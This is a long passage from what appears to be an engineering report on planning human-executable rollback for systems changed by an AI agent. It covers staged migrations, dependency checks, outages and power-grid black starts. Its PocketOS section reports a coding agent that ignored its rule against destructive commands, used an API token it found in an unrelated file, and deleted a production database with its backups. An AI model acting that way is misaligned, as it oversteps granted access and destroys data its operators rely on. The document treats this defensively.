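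The baseline needs to be chosen carefully because the previous version may also be faulty. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* points out that it may have been released only an hour earlier, and recommends marking a specific version as known to be good so that nobody has to search for one during an incident. This advice is about restoring an agent's own instructions and permissions, but it applies equally to the booking company's services. Restoring the agent would not undo changes it had already made elsewhere.

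### Splitting one database change into five stages

The booking company keeps its reservations in a database table whose `price` column holds dollars and cents as a decimal number. Because some programs round the decimals wrongly, the agent plans to replace that column with a `price_cents` column, which stores the price as a whole number of cents. One service, running on six servers, writes the prices, and nine other services read them.

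The agent could replace the column and install new versions of all ten services at once. If something then went wrong, the engineers could not simply reinstall the old versions, because those depend on a column that would no longer exist.

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by the Amazon engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri, explains how Amazon avoids this problem. In his example, a team wants to switch the format in which a group of servers stores data from XML to JSON. In the first phase, Prepare, the team updates every server to read both formats but continue writing XML. In the second, Activate, the servers start writing JSON. The team can safely undo Activate, because the previous version can read both formats. But once the servers have written JSON, the team cannot safely undo Prepare as well, because the original software cannot read that data. Amazon's teams therefore usually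 wait a few days between the phases, until they are confident that they will not need the original version.

The price change needs more stages, because the old and new values sit side by side for a while.

| Stage | What the agent does | How the engineers undo it | Simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add | Adds an empty `price_cents` column | Delete the new column | Yes |
| 2. Write to both | Makes the reservation service fill in both columns, then copies older prices across | Reinstall the service's previous version and ignore the new column | Yes |
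| 3. Move readers | Makes the nine services read `price_cents` | Reinstall their previous versions | Yes |
| 4. Stop writing the old column | Makes the reservation service fill in only `price_cents` | Reinstall the version that writes to both, then copy the missing prices back | No |
| 5. Remove | Deletes `price` | Recreate the column, recalculate every price, then undo stage 4 | No |

The rollback stops being simple at stage 4, when the first reservation is stored with its price only in the new column. From that point the old column is out of date, even before the more obviously dangerous step of deleting it. An agent that combined stages 4 and 5 would leave the engineers no chance to find a problem while the old column still existed.

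If the new column could hold something the old one could not, such as a price in euros, simple rollback would stop being possible earlier, at the first reservation in euros. The `price` column would have no correct value for that reservation, even while the service was still writing to both columns.

Stage 2 is complete only when all six servers have the new version. AWS checks every server, because many deployment tools can report success once a minimum number are healthy. If one of the booking company's servers still ran the old version, about a sixth of new reservations would have no price in cents, and the nine services would show blanks at stage 3. A fixed script should therefore compare the columns and block stage 3 unless every row matches.

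The order of the steps matters as well. To return from stage 3 to the beginning, the engineers must move the readers back to `price` before they stop the reservation service from filling in `price_cents`, because otherwise the readers would be using a column that is no longer being filled. The booking company has this problem because it temporarily keeps two copies of the data. In Amazon's example, the servers keep only one copy, so writers must go back before readers to avoid writing a format that some readers cannot read. An engineer who has learned one order could easily apply it to the other case, which is a good reason to write the order down.

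Very small changes can also need stages. Amazon's other example is two servers that exchange a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives. Changing the interval to ten seconds alters a single number, but servers running the old version will then cut off those running the new one. The team first has to make every server accept ten seconds without a signal.

### How long to wait between stages

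Brooker (2022) argues that releasing software in stages helps only if enough time passes between stages for faults to appear, and only if someone is looking for them. The method depends on faults appearing fairly soon.

Suppose the finance department runs a refund report on the first of each month. The report also reads `price`, but it is missing from the agent's list of readers. A three-day wait after stage 4 would probably end before the report ran. When AWS tests upgrades and downgrades, each stage lasts long enough for every scheduled job to run at least once. By the same standard, the booking company should keep the old column until after the next refund report.

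The agent could finish all five stages in minutes, so waiting several weeks slows the change considerably. Here, the delay before stage 5 has little downside beyond storing an unused column for longer. A similar delay would be harder to justify for an urgent security fix.

### The plan for undoing stage 4

On the first of the month, eleven days after stage 4, the refund report comes out with blank prices. Under the company's plan for undoing stage 4, any blank or outdated price triggers a rollback, which any engineer on duty can order. The rollback returns six servers from version 52 of the reservation service to version 51, which fills in both columns. The plan no longer works once `price` has been deleted. Its first two commands run the company's own fixed scripts.

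| Step | Command | Expected result | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `agent-off` | No agent sessions remain | A session is still open after 2 minutes |
| 2 | `deploy reservations 51` | All six servers report version 51 | Any server still reports 52 after 10 minutes |
| 3 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM reservations WHERE price IS DISTINCT FROM price_cents / 100.0;` | About 1,000 for each day since stage 4 | The number is more than double that |
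| 4 | `UPDATE reservations SET price = price_cents / 100.0 WHERE price IS DISTINCT FROM price_cents / 100.0;` | The same number as in step 3, or slightly fewer | The number is higher than in step 3 |
| 5 | Repeat step 3 | 0 | Any other number |
| 6 | Run the refund report and make a test booking | No blank prices, and the booking has the same price in both columns | Anything else |

Step 3 counts the reservations whose two prices disagree, including those with no old price, and should find about 11,000. If it finds 300,000, something else has altered the prices, and copying them across would spread the error. Step 4 writes only to the old column, so reservations that customers made or changed since stage 4 keep their correct prices in `price_cents`. The count may fall slightly between steps 3 and 4 because version 51 corrects a reservation whenever a customer changes it.

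The servers have to come before the copying. If the engineer copied the prices first, version 52 would go on creating blanks behind her.

She has to be able to read a simple database command and recognise a wrong number, which is a reasonable minimum for anyone on the rota. She does not need to know why the agent chose whole cents. The company would still need to time and rehearse the steps.

### Who should write the plan

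The agent can draft the plan, as long as people can read it and carry it out. It already has the details of the change and can readily write out a long list of commands. The main danger is that the plan may contain the same mistake as the change. An agent that did not know about the refund report would leave it out of both the list of readers and the final check, so comparing the two documents would not reveal the omission.

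An engineer should therefore establish some facts without using the agent's draft. For the price change, she could use at least a month of the database's own logs to list the programs that read the column. A colleague who has not seen the change could then follow the draft on a spare copy of the system. Wherever the colleague has to ask a question, the plan is missing something. NIST recommends similar independence at a higher level, where people not directly involved in developing the system would design the change process.

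The engineers can't rehearse every change, and they can't closely read 120 plans a day either. Instead, they could write one template for each type of change. The agent would fill in the names and version numbers, and a fixed script would check that those names and versions exist. The engineers would read in full only the plans that fit no template.

A one-button rollback is also acceptable if its script is fixed and reviewed. AWS recommends automated rollback of an agent's own instructions and permissions in under five minutes, and treats a longer time as a sign of too many manual steps or unprepared dependencies. A fixed script can meet that target and still count as unaided human work.

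A single-button rollback may fail halfway. If the script stops after its fourth command, the engineer has to know which commands have run and whether she can safely repeat the fourth. The script should therefore print each step as it finishes, and the written plan should list the same steps in the same order so that she can continue by hand.

### Undo steps from an automated planner

A program can also work out the rollback steps itself. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) describes a prototype for administrators of systems on AWS. Weber and colleagues note that a few wrong commands there can delete a disk in live use. The administrator first saves a checkpoint, a description of which servers, disks and network addresses exist and how they are connected. To undo later changes, the program examines the current state and searches for a sequence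 of AWS commands that leads back to the checkpoint. This "AI planning" searches through formal descriptions of the commands and does not involve a language model.

According to Weber and colleagues, the simpler method of running the opposite of each command in reverse order does not work on AWS. One reason is automatic scaling. Suppose someone changes a rule so that AWS keeps six servers running instead of four, and AWS starts two more. If an engineer deletes the two extra servers first, AWS replaces them because the rule still requires six. She has to change the rule back first.

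No command can restore a deleted disk, so the prototype intercepts each deletion and only marks the item as deleted until the administrator confirms the changes. The booking company could use a similar approach at stage 5 by renaming the `price` column for a month before deleting it. Any program that still used the column would fail, and the engineers could undo the renaming with one command before following the stage 4 plan.

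In tests on about 70 planning problems, the planner found sequences of several dozen steps in under three seconds. The full prototype handled only selected types of resource. Its checkpoints also left out each resource's contents, so it could restart a server but could not restore a changed file on it.

A sequence that suits a program may not suit a person. Sixty commands at two minutes each would take an engineer two hours. The planner also prepares alternative routes in case a command fails, and a tired person may find these harder to follow than a program would. A sequence that an engineer will rely on should be short enough for the time available, produce a visible result after each step and have few branches.

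She should also have it before the emergency, because a sequence the planner generates at 3 a.m. is not a fixed script until somebody has read and tested it. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues) adds a check that identifies beforehand which operations cannot be undone, and why. For the booking company, this check may be more useful than the generated steps, because the agent can still redesign the change before making it.

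A saved rollback sequence fits only the state the planner expected. If the agent has since added a seventh server, the saved steps may leave that server running the wrong version. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) addresses how to detect actions that can be undone from some states but not from others. Before running the first command, the engineer should check that the system matches the plan's starting state, and stop if it doesn't.

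## Keeping the means of rollback separate from what can fail

The plan for undoing stage 4 could be useless even if every command in it is right. Suppose the company keeps the plan in an online handbook that requires the company login, and the agent's latest change has broken the login service. The engineer on duty can't read the plan, and even if she remembers the commands, she can't run `deploy` without logging in.

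A rollback may require backups, passwords, a network, documents or even building locks that depend on the failed system. An agent adds a second danger, because its permissions may let it change or delete any of these.

### Asking what each step needs

An engineer can look for these dependencies by listing what must already be working for each step to succeed. For each item, she asks whether the faulty change could have broken it and whether the agent could alter or delete it. If either is possible, the step needs another route. She checks that route the same way, and continues until she reaches something that needs none of the company's systems, such as a printed page.

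A rollback step can safely depend on something that an earlier step restores. If it depends on something that only a later step restores, the plan is circular and nobody can start it. A power station has the same problem if it needs electricity from the grid to start.

Here is the check for restoring the 600 permissions.

| Step | What must already be working | What could go wrong | Separate route |
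|---|---|---|---|
| Read the plan | Online handbook and company login | The new permissions lock the engineers out | Printed plan in the operations room |
| Call the other engineers | Company chat and company login | The same lockout | Mobile numbers on paper |
| Switch off the agent | An administrator's account | The agent has changed who is an administrator | Emergency account |
| Fetch the old values | The account that stores them | The agent has deleted them | Copy in an account the agent cannot use |
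| Run the script | The script and the server that runs it | The agent has edited the script | Reviewed copy on a separate machine |

The second round of questions often reveals problems the first one missed. For example, the emergency account may be out of the agent's reach, but if its password is in a password manager that opens with the company login, nobody can get the password when that login fails.

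Extra backups do not remove a shared dependency. Suppose each of two copies has a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 0.5% chance that a single event, such as misuse of a shared password, destroys both. The chance of losing both copies is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*²

where *c* is the chance of the shared event and *p* the chance that one copy fails by itself. The result is 0.51%, about 50 times the 0.01% for two independent copies. A third copy under the same password lowers it only to 0.50%, so the company would gain far more by giving one of the first two copies a different password.

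### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.

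To do this, the agent needed an API token, which serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes. With one API call, the agent deleted the production volume and its volume-level backups. This took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

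The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation an agent gives when asked afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, but the token's permissions were dangerous whatever its reason.

Accounts of the loss differ mainly because they were written on different days. Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything. His newest usable backup was three months old. He had restored it, but on Saturday his customers could not see the bookings of people arriving to collect cars. He spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

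On 27 April the founder posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". Reports of a permanent three-month loss are therefore out of date. The incident still disrupted PocketOS over the weekend, and the company would still have had to combine the recovered data with whatever its customers had entered in the meantime.

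The two companies describe the backups differently. Crane said that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quoted a line from its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He said Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but did not say which copy Railway used. On either account, PocketOS's staff could not restore Friday's data themselves and had to wait for Railway without knowing how long it would take. PocketOS therefore had no human-executable rollback, even though a good copy existed.

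Other customers cannot assume the host will recover their data. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user who had deleted data inside a database asked for similar help. Someone replied that this was a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to the API and to the backups. Crane said Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, but Abdelwahab listed narrower types, including one that can be restricted to a single environment. Abdelwahab admitted that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented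 the deletion.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 disabled nearly every means of repairing it, though no AI agent was involved. Santosh Janardhan, a senior infrastructure executive at the company, explained the cause the next day in an engineering post, *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, staff ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

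The company's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, then became unreachable. Facebook had designed them to stop advertising their location to the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, since that usually meant their own connection was bad. This time all of them had lost contact, so they all stopped advertising their location while still running. Users could not find the site, and engineers lost many of the internal tools they would normally use to investigate an outage.

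The engineers could not repair the network remotely because Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails, was down too. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours. Facebook had practised losing an entire region but had never simulated losing the whole backbone.

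Janardhan thought that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event, which is reasonable for a company that many people want to break into. Such a company can still decide in advance who can open which door, and check that they can do so when the network is down.

### Separate routes and what they cost

Backups need to be controlled by credentials that the agent cannot use. The agent's own account can be allowed to add copies but not to delete or overwrite them, and engineers can protect the restore scripts in the same way. The company then has to pay for a second account and more storage, and protect another store of customer data. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, staff must be able to erase it from the backups too.

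Backups with a separate password still depend on the provider if it also hosts the live system. Google Cloud once deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, and copies in other regions did not help, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The fund recovered because it also had a backup with another company. On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. A customer with all its backups at Railway could have done little but wait.

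The company also has to keep copies for long enough. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies that last 6 days, weekly ones that last 27 and monthly ones that last 89. The defect behind the Exchange Online outage was about four months old, so on that schedule all the copies made before it would have expired.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. But if an agent deletes something at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. For data that only the monthly refund report uses, the delay should be longer than a month. During the delay, the company pays to store data it may not want, and confidential files can still be stolen. The delay also has to apply to every route by which the agent can delete data, and it doesn't protect data that the agent overwrites.

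Offline copies of plans and keys let engineers start when the login service is down. The company can't print 120 new plans a day, but it can print the template for each type of change and export the day's details to a separate machine every night. The keys to encrypted backups need to be stored elsewhere. Many companies discovered the same problem when they had to unlock computers after the CrowdStrike failure. Paper goes out of date, and anyone who finds a printed password can use it, so somebody has to replace old pages and control access to the safe. If only the head of operations can open the safe, engineers can't start the rollback until they reach her.

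An emergency account lets engineers in when normal accounts fail. It should work without the company's login service, and the agent should have no permission to use, change or remove it. An account with enough access to repair almost anything can also do almost any damage. The PocketOS agent searched files for a token and found one, so the company should never save this account's password where an agent can read it. A physical security key in the safe is better. Every use should alert several people, which discourages engineers from using the account for routine work.

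The cheapest measure is a backup communication channel. The engineers could carry a printed list of mobile numbers and agree on a conference line that doesn't use company accounts. During the Exchange Online outage, a plan that began with an email would have stalled for most of a day. A backup channel also makes impersonation easier, because a stranger could call and claim to be the database expert. To check, the engineers can hang up and call the expert on her listed number.

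### CI Fortify

American and allied agencies now ask operators of critical infrastructure to go further and prepare to run without any outside connections. CISA launched its CI Fortify initiative on 5 May 2026. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government* (2026), CISA told operators to plan for a conflict in which intruders already have some access to their control networks, and the internet, phones and vendors may be unavailable.

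The initiative has two aims, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting from outside networks and suppliers while continuing to deliver essential services. Operators should choose their priority customers, decide how much service those customers need, and prepare for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated".

Recovery covers what happens if isolation fails. TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative* quotes CISA's definition, which includes documenting systems, backing up critical files, and practising either replacing systems or "the transition to manual". CISA also warns that operators may need licensing servers and business network connections to restore a system. A licensing server confirms that a customer has paid for a program before the program will run. A plant's control software, even if restored perfectly from an offline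 copy, might not start because it cannot reach the vendor. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wants equipment vendors to remove such barriers.

On 28 July CISA (2026) announced detailed advice on isolation, written with Australian and other partners. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), lists services that control systems often share with office systems, including backup, login, DNS, storage, security certificates, clock synchronisation, and the systems that hold configuration files. The list is a good starting point for a dependency check in any company, because people easily forget things like clocks and certificates. Operators should remove any of these dependencies that would impede isolation, and should not let anyone control backup generators from a less critical network.

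The agencies also recommend isolating systems in stages and agreeing on the trigger for each stage beforehand. In their example, an electricity company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then every link between the office and the control systems. It then cuts its less important links to other control networks and finally isolates the vital systems completely. An agent on a rented model would normally be offline from the third stage, perhaps for weeks.

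Operators should keep a secure paper copy of the isolation plan and periodically test the isolation of all their vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. The guidance uses "must" to describe good practice and does not itself create legal duties.

Isolation also has drawbacks. Isolated systems miss security updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening in them, and staff have to carry data in on removable drives that may be infected. Normal exchanges between systems stop, so people have to do some of that work by hand.

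The booking company could not isolate itself for long, because it sells over the internet. For vital systems that have to stay online, the agencies recommend stronger protection at the boundary and being able to rebuild the systems completely and quickly. They have published less on how to rebuild them. In September CISA was still assessing how well organisations could isolate and recover, and planned to turn the findings into recovery guidance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

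## Planning to restart a whole system: black start on power grids

Most power stations need electricity to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and control equipment. Normally they take it from the grid. After a total blackout, operators have to begin with the few stations that can start without grid power and rebuild the grid from them, which is called a *black start*.

The booking company could face a similar job. If it lost trust in everything its agent had done since Sunday and shut down all 40 services, its engineers would have a saved copy of each one but would still have to decide which to start first.

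### From one generator to a working grid

A black start usually goes as follows.

1. Operators open circuit breakers, the large switches on the network, to divide it into sections and disconnect the customers. Otherwise the first generator to start would have to supply everybody.
2. They start a generator that needs only a battery or a small diesel engine. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because opening their water gates takes little power.
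3. They connect that generator to a larger station along a chosen set of lines, called a *cranking path*. The larger station uses the power to start its own pumps and fans.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks, which gives the generators a steady load to work against.
5. The running stations and their customers now form an *island*, a small grid of its own. Operators often build several islands at once in different regions.
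6. They synchronise two islands, which means matching their frequency, their voltage and the timing of their alternating current, and then close the breaker between them. Joining islands that do not match can damage generators or black out both.

The blocks in step 4 have to be small because of frequency. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. When customers take more power than the generators are producing, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Just after operators add a block of load, it falls at a rate of

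*f* × *P* ÷ (2*E*)

where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* the added load in megawatts (MW) and *E* the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. A small island with one 30 MW generator might store 90 megawatt-seconds. Adding 5 MW would make its frequency fall by 50 × 5 ÷ 180, or about 1.4 Hz every second. If the generator disconnects at 47.5 Hz to protect itself, the island has less than two seconds. The generator's governor, an automatic device that lets in more water or fuel, has to respond within that time.

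On a larger island that stores 2,000 megawatt-seconds, the same 5 MW lowers the frequency by only 0.06 Hz a second. Operators can therefore add bigger blocks as the island grows. When Portugal restarted its grid in 2025, the first steps were about 5 MW, according to *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, an account by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC.

Voltage also limits the order in which operators can reconnect the grid. A long line with almost no load pushes the voltage up, so operators may need to connect customers at the far end before they can safely extend the network. This sometimes means reconnecting an unimportant industrial estate before a hospital that has its own generator.

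Operators can't save time by reloading the grid's earlier state, even if their computers recorded every breaker's position a minute before the blackout and could restore those positions in seconds. Doing so would connect the whole country's demand to stations that are not running. Demand may also be higher than before, because refrigerators and heaters all switch on at once after a few hours without power. Some power lines may also have fallen. Operators therefore build a new state that supplies the same customers, which is not strictly speaking a rollback.

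Stations also take time to start even when the grid is working. Shortly before the 2025 blackout, Spain's grid operator asked several plants how soon they could connect to help steady the voltage. The fastest needed an hour and a half, according to the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, and the grid collapsed before that plant was ready.

### What the North American standard requires

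The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grids. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005) covers restarting a grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2018) approved the current US version, EOP-005-3, and still listed it as the approved version in a more recent filing.

FERC's *Requirements and Measures Attachment* requires each company that operates a transmission network to have a written restoration plan, which a regional coordinator must approve. The plan lists every self-starting generator, with its location, capacity and type. It also lists the cranking paths, which carry power from those generators to start others, and the first switching steps on each path. It gives the acceptable limits for voltage and frequency and identifies the loads that operators need to keep the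 generators stable. Nuclear plants get special treatment because they need outside power even when shut down.

The plan also has a defined end. It applies until the grid is stable enough that operators can reconnect blocks of customers in whatever order they think best, rather than in the order needed to keep frequency and voltage within limits.

The other main duties are these.

| Subject | Minimum requirement |
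|---|---|
| Copies | The latest approved plan in the main and backup control rooms before it takes effect |
| Review | Every year |
| Verification that the plan works | Every five years, by simulation, testing or analysis of real events |
| Test of each self-starting generator | Every three calendar years |
| Training for control-room operators | Every year |
| Training for field staff with unusual restart tasks | Two hours every two calendar years |
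| Training for staff who start the generators | Two hours every two calendar years |

Some of these requirements are weaker than they look. The control-room copies may be electronic, which is a poor choice if the computers that hold them fail too. A company can verify its plan entirely by simulation. In the generator test, staff start the unit without help from the grid and then energise a bus, the set of conductors to which a station's equipment connects. They need not send power along the cranking path or start the next station. If they can't energise the bus during the test, they may instead confirm that the unit is capable of it. The standard also sets no deadline for restoring supply, so a company could comply with a plan that takes a week.

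The rule on updates is stricter and would be worth copying for an AI-run system. The company must submit a revised plan before making a planned, permanent change to the grid that would affect its ability to carry out the plan. For unplanned changes, it has 90 days. The owner of a self-starting generator has only 24 hours to report a known change in what the unit can do.

### What FERC and NERC found when they looked at the plans

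FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies have jointly reviewed how companies apply these rules. For their first report, in January 2016, they examined nine companies and judged their restoration plans thorough and highly detailed. The companies volunteered, so the report is better evidence of what a good plan looks like than of how good the average plan is.

A follow-up, *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS* (2017), addresses unaided recovery more directly. SCADA shows operators the state of distant equipment and lets them switch it remotely. An EMS, or energy management system, is software that analyses the data SCADA collects. The reviewers asked eight companies, again volunteers, whether they could restart their grids with both systems down. All eight expected to succeed, but more slowly, because they would have to send people to substations to read meters and operate breakers, and coordinate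 them by telephone or radio. The reviewers recommended that companies plan for the extra staff and backup communications, and include the loss of these systems in training.

These were assessments of plans, and none of the eight had to restart a blacked-out region that way. Still, the companies could at least say what each computer did and who would do it instead, and the booking company should be able to do the same for its agent.

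In 2018 the same bodies published a study of the self-starting generators. Some companies had lost units to retirement, but the participants said they still had enough. The study encouraged broader tests, in which the generator energises part of the cranking path or helps start the next station, which would cover much of what the required test leaves out.

Bad weather can also disable several black-start units at once. When extreme cold hit Texas in February 2021, most of the state's contracted black-start units broke down, lost output or failed to start at some point, according to the FERC and NERC inquiry. The same cold nearly caused a total grid collapse, but operators narrowly avoided it and didn't need the units.

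### South Australia, September 2016

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes damaged transmission lines in South Australia. Several wind farms cut their output after repeated dips in voltage, the main link to neighbouring Victoria overloaded and disconnected, and the whole state, about 850,000 customers, lost power. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, described the restart in its final report of March 2017.

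AEMO had contracted two power stations to provide restart services, but neither delivered them as planned. At Quarantine Power Station, a small generator was supposed to start a larger one. In its report, AEMO attributed the failure to the order in which people had switched the equipment, which caused a breaker to trip. At Mintaro, the diesel generator that should have started the main turbine developed an electrical fault.

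Operators restarted the state's grid anyway by bringing in power from Victoria. They re-energised the link and used it to supply the large station at Torrens Island, near Adelaide. The first customers had electricity again within about three hours. By midnight, operators had restored 80 to 90% of the load that the damaged network could still carry. Some customers in the north did not get power back until 11 October, after crews had repaired or bypassed the fallen lines.

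The failure at Quarantine is the more instructive of the two. The switching sequence was wrong and would have failed every time, so a test under realistic conditions would probably have exposed it. A diesel engine, by contrast, can break down at any time, and a second one is a reasonable protection. After the blackout, the station changed its switching sequence and passed a new test. AEMO also recommended tests that come closer to the conditions of a real restart.

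### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, published a preliminary timeline of the recovery.

| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco is live again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations have begun black starts |
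| 13:35 | A second connection from France, further east, is live again |
| 16:11 | First successful black start in Portugal |
| 17:26 | Second successful black start in Portugal |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

Spain had outside power within 11 minutes, and its operators used it while they built islands of their own. By 15:30 they had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal was in a harder position because its only land neighbour, Spain, was also dark. It had to begin with its two contracted stations, the hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode and the gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro. PAC World reports that the requests to start went out at 12:35 and 12:43. The earliest attempts failed, and the first success came about three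 and a half hours after the requests. The second took nearly five hours.

REN, the Portuguese grid operator, then reconnected customers near the two stations and worked outwards, as it explained that day in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025). The line from Spain sped this up considerably. By 23:00 Spanish time, 85 of Portugal's 89 substations and switching stations had power, according to REN's *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025).

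Some homes can still be without electricity after the whole transmission grid is restored. In Spain, all the transmission substations were live by 04:00, but operators did not restore 99.95% of demand until 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

The restart had many setbacks. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported that operators had to rebuild some islands, and Power Peak Digest mentions lines that tripped repeatedly. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, which summarises the final report of March 2026, also describes communication problems between several local network companies and large users. The Portuguese government (2026) drew attention to how long telecommunications can run without mains power. If operators depend on telephone calls to coordinate a restart, they have to restore power to the telephone exchanges before the exchanges' batteries run out.

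Even so, both countries restored their transmission grids, one in under 12 hours and the other in under 16. A plan that allowed no time for failed starts would have been wrong within the first hour. The operators coped because they had several ways to begin restoring power, and a failure in one place did not stop work elsewhere.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) has a separate set of recommendations on restoration, covering black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. The panel wants tests every three years or after significant changes to a generator's voltage control or protection systems, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The second condition is more useful for equipment that changes often. Portugal's regulator ordered REN to contract two more self-starting plants, due to be available from 1 January 2026, according to AMAN Alliance.

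Total blackouts are rare, and two cases are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate for self-starting generators. But the only two contracted stations in South Australia failed, and both in Portugal needed more than one attempt. A neighbouring grid helped greatly in each place. A planner should assume that the first attempt may fail, and consider what happens if the neighbours have no power to supply.

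### Automatic restart in Great Britain

Great Britain has traditionally planned to restart from large power stations, many of which have closed or will close. Distributed ReStart, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022, looked for a way to use the smaller generators connected to local networks instead. The national system operator, then called National Grid ESO, led the project with the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI.

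In the project's design, one "anchor" generator energises a local network, and other generators, batteries and customers then join it. An automatic controller keeps the network balanced. When a block of load connects, one part of the controller reacts within a fraction of a second, for example by changing a battery's output. A slower part adjusts the generators so that there is enough spare power for the next block.

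The project considered manual control inadequate partly because it would be too slow. By the formula above, a 5 MW block could bring down an island with one small generator in less than two seconds, which is too little time to telephone a battery operator. The governor on the anchor generator would help, but it might not be fast or strong enough.

The other reason was workload. Engineers at local network companies are used to switching equipment, but they don't normally balance supply and demand, which is the national operator's job. In a national blackout they might have to run several islands at once, each with multiple small generators. Trained staff on site do much of this work at large power stations, but a small wind farm may have nobody there.

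The Iberian blackout supports the argument about speed. As the voltage rose in Spain, operators were connecting shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand. ENTSO-E's panel found that this was too slow to connect the remaining reactors in time. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large generator loss. People had no real chance of stopping the collapse, but they managed the restart over the following hours.

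If the automatic controller failed, engineers could still use the established method wherever large stations were available to start the grid and send power to the local networks. Control engineers also kept the decision to begin a restart. In principle, they could run a small island themselves by adding load in blocks that the anchor generator can handle unaided. With 1 MW blocks, the frequency in the example would fall by about 0.3 Hz a second, giving the governor roughly nine seconds to respond. Restoring 20 MW would then take 20 steps instead of 4, or 200 minutes instead of 40 at ten minutes a step.

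This slower method is limited by the smallest section of the network that engineers can switch. If that section carries 3 MW, they can't add 1 MW at a time, and would need more switches, a stronger generator or power from outside. Planners can and should check this beforehand, because an area with no other source of power would have no manual fallback.

The project's live trials in southern Scotland energised parts of the network from a hydroelectric station and from a biomass plant. They showed that small generators can carry out the first steps of a restart, but did not restart an area after a real blackout.

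Distributed ReStart fairly challenges the idea that people should always be able to do the job by hand, but it does not show that they need AI. The controller is fast, ordinary automation with a narrow task, and engineers can specify its responses and test them against simulated faults, as they do with an aircraft's flight computers. The booking company could accept a similar tool for a restart on the same terms, provided it runs when the agent and its provider are unavailable.

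### A restart order for the booking company

Suppose the company shuts down all 40 services. Copying the files back from Sunday night's baseline takes an hour. That restores the programs and their data, but the system isn't working yet. Connections between services are gone, messages are waiting in queues, and thousands of customers are reloading the website.

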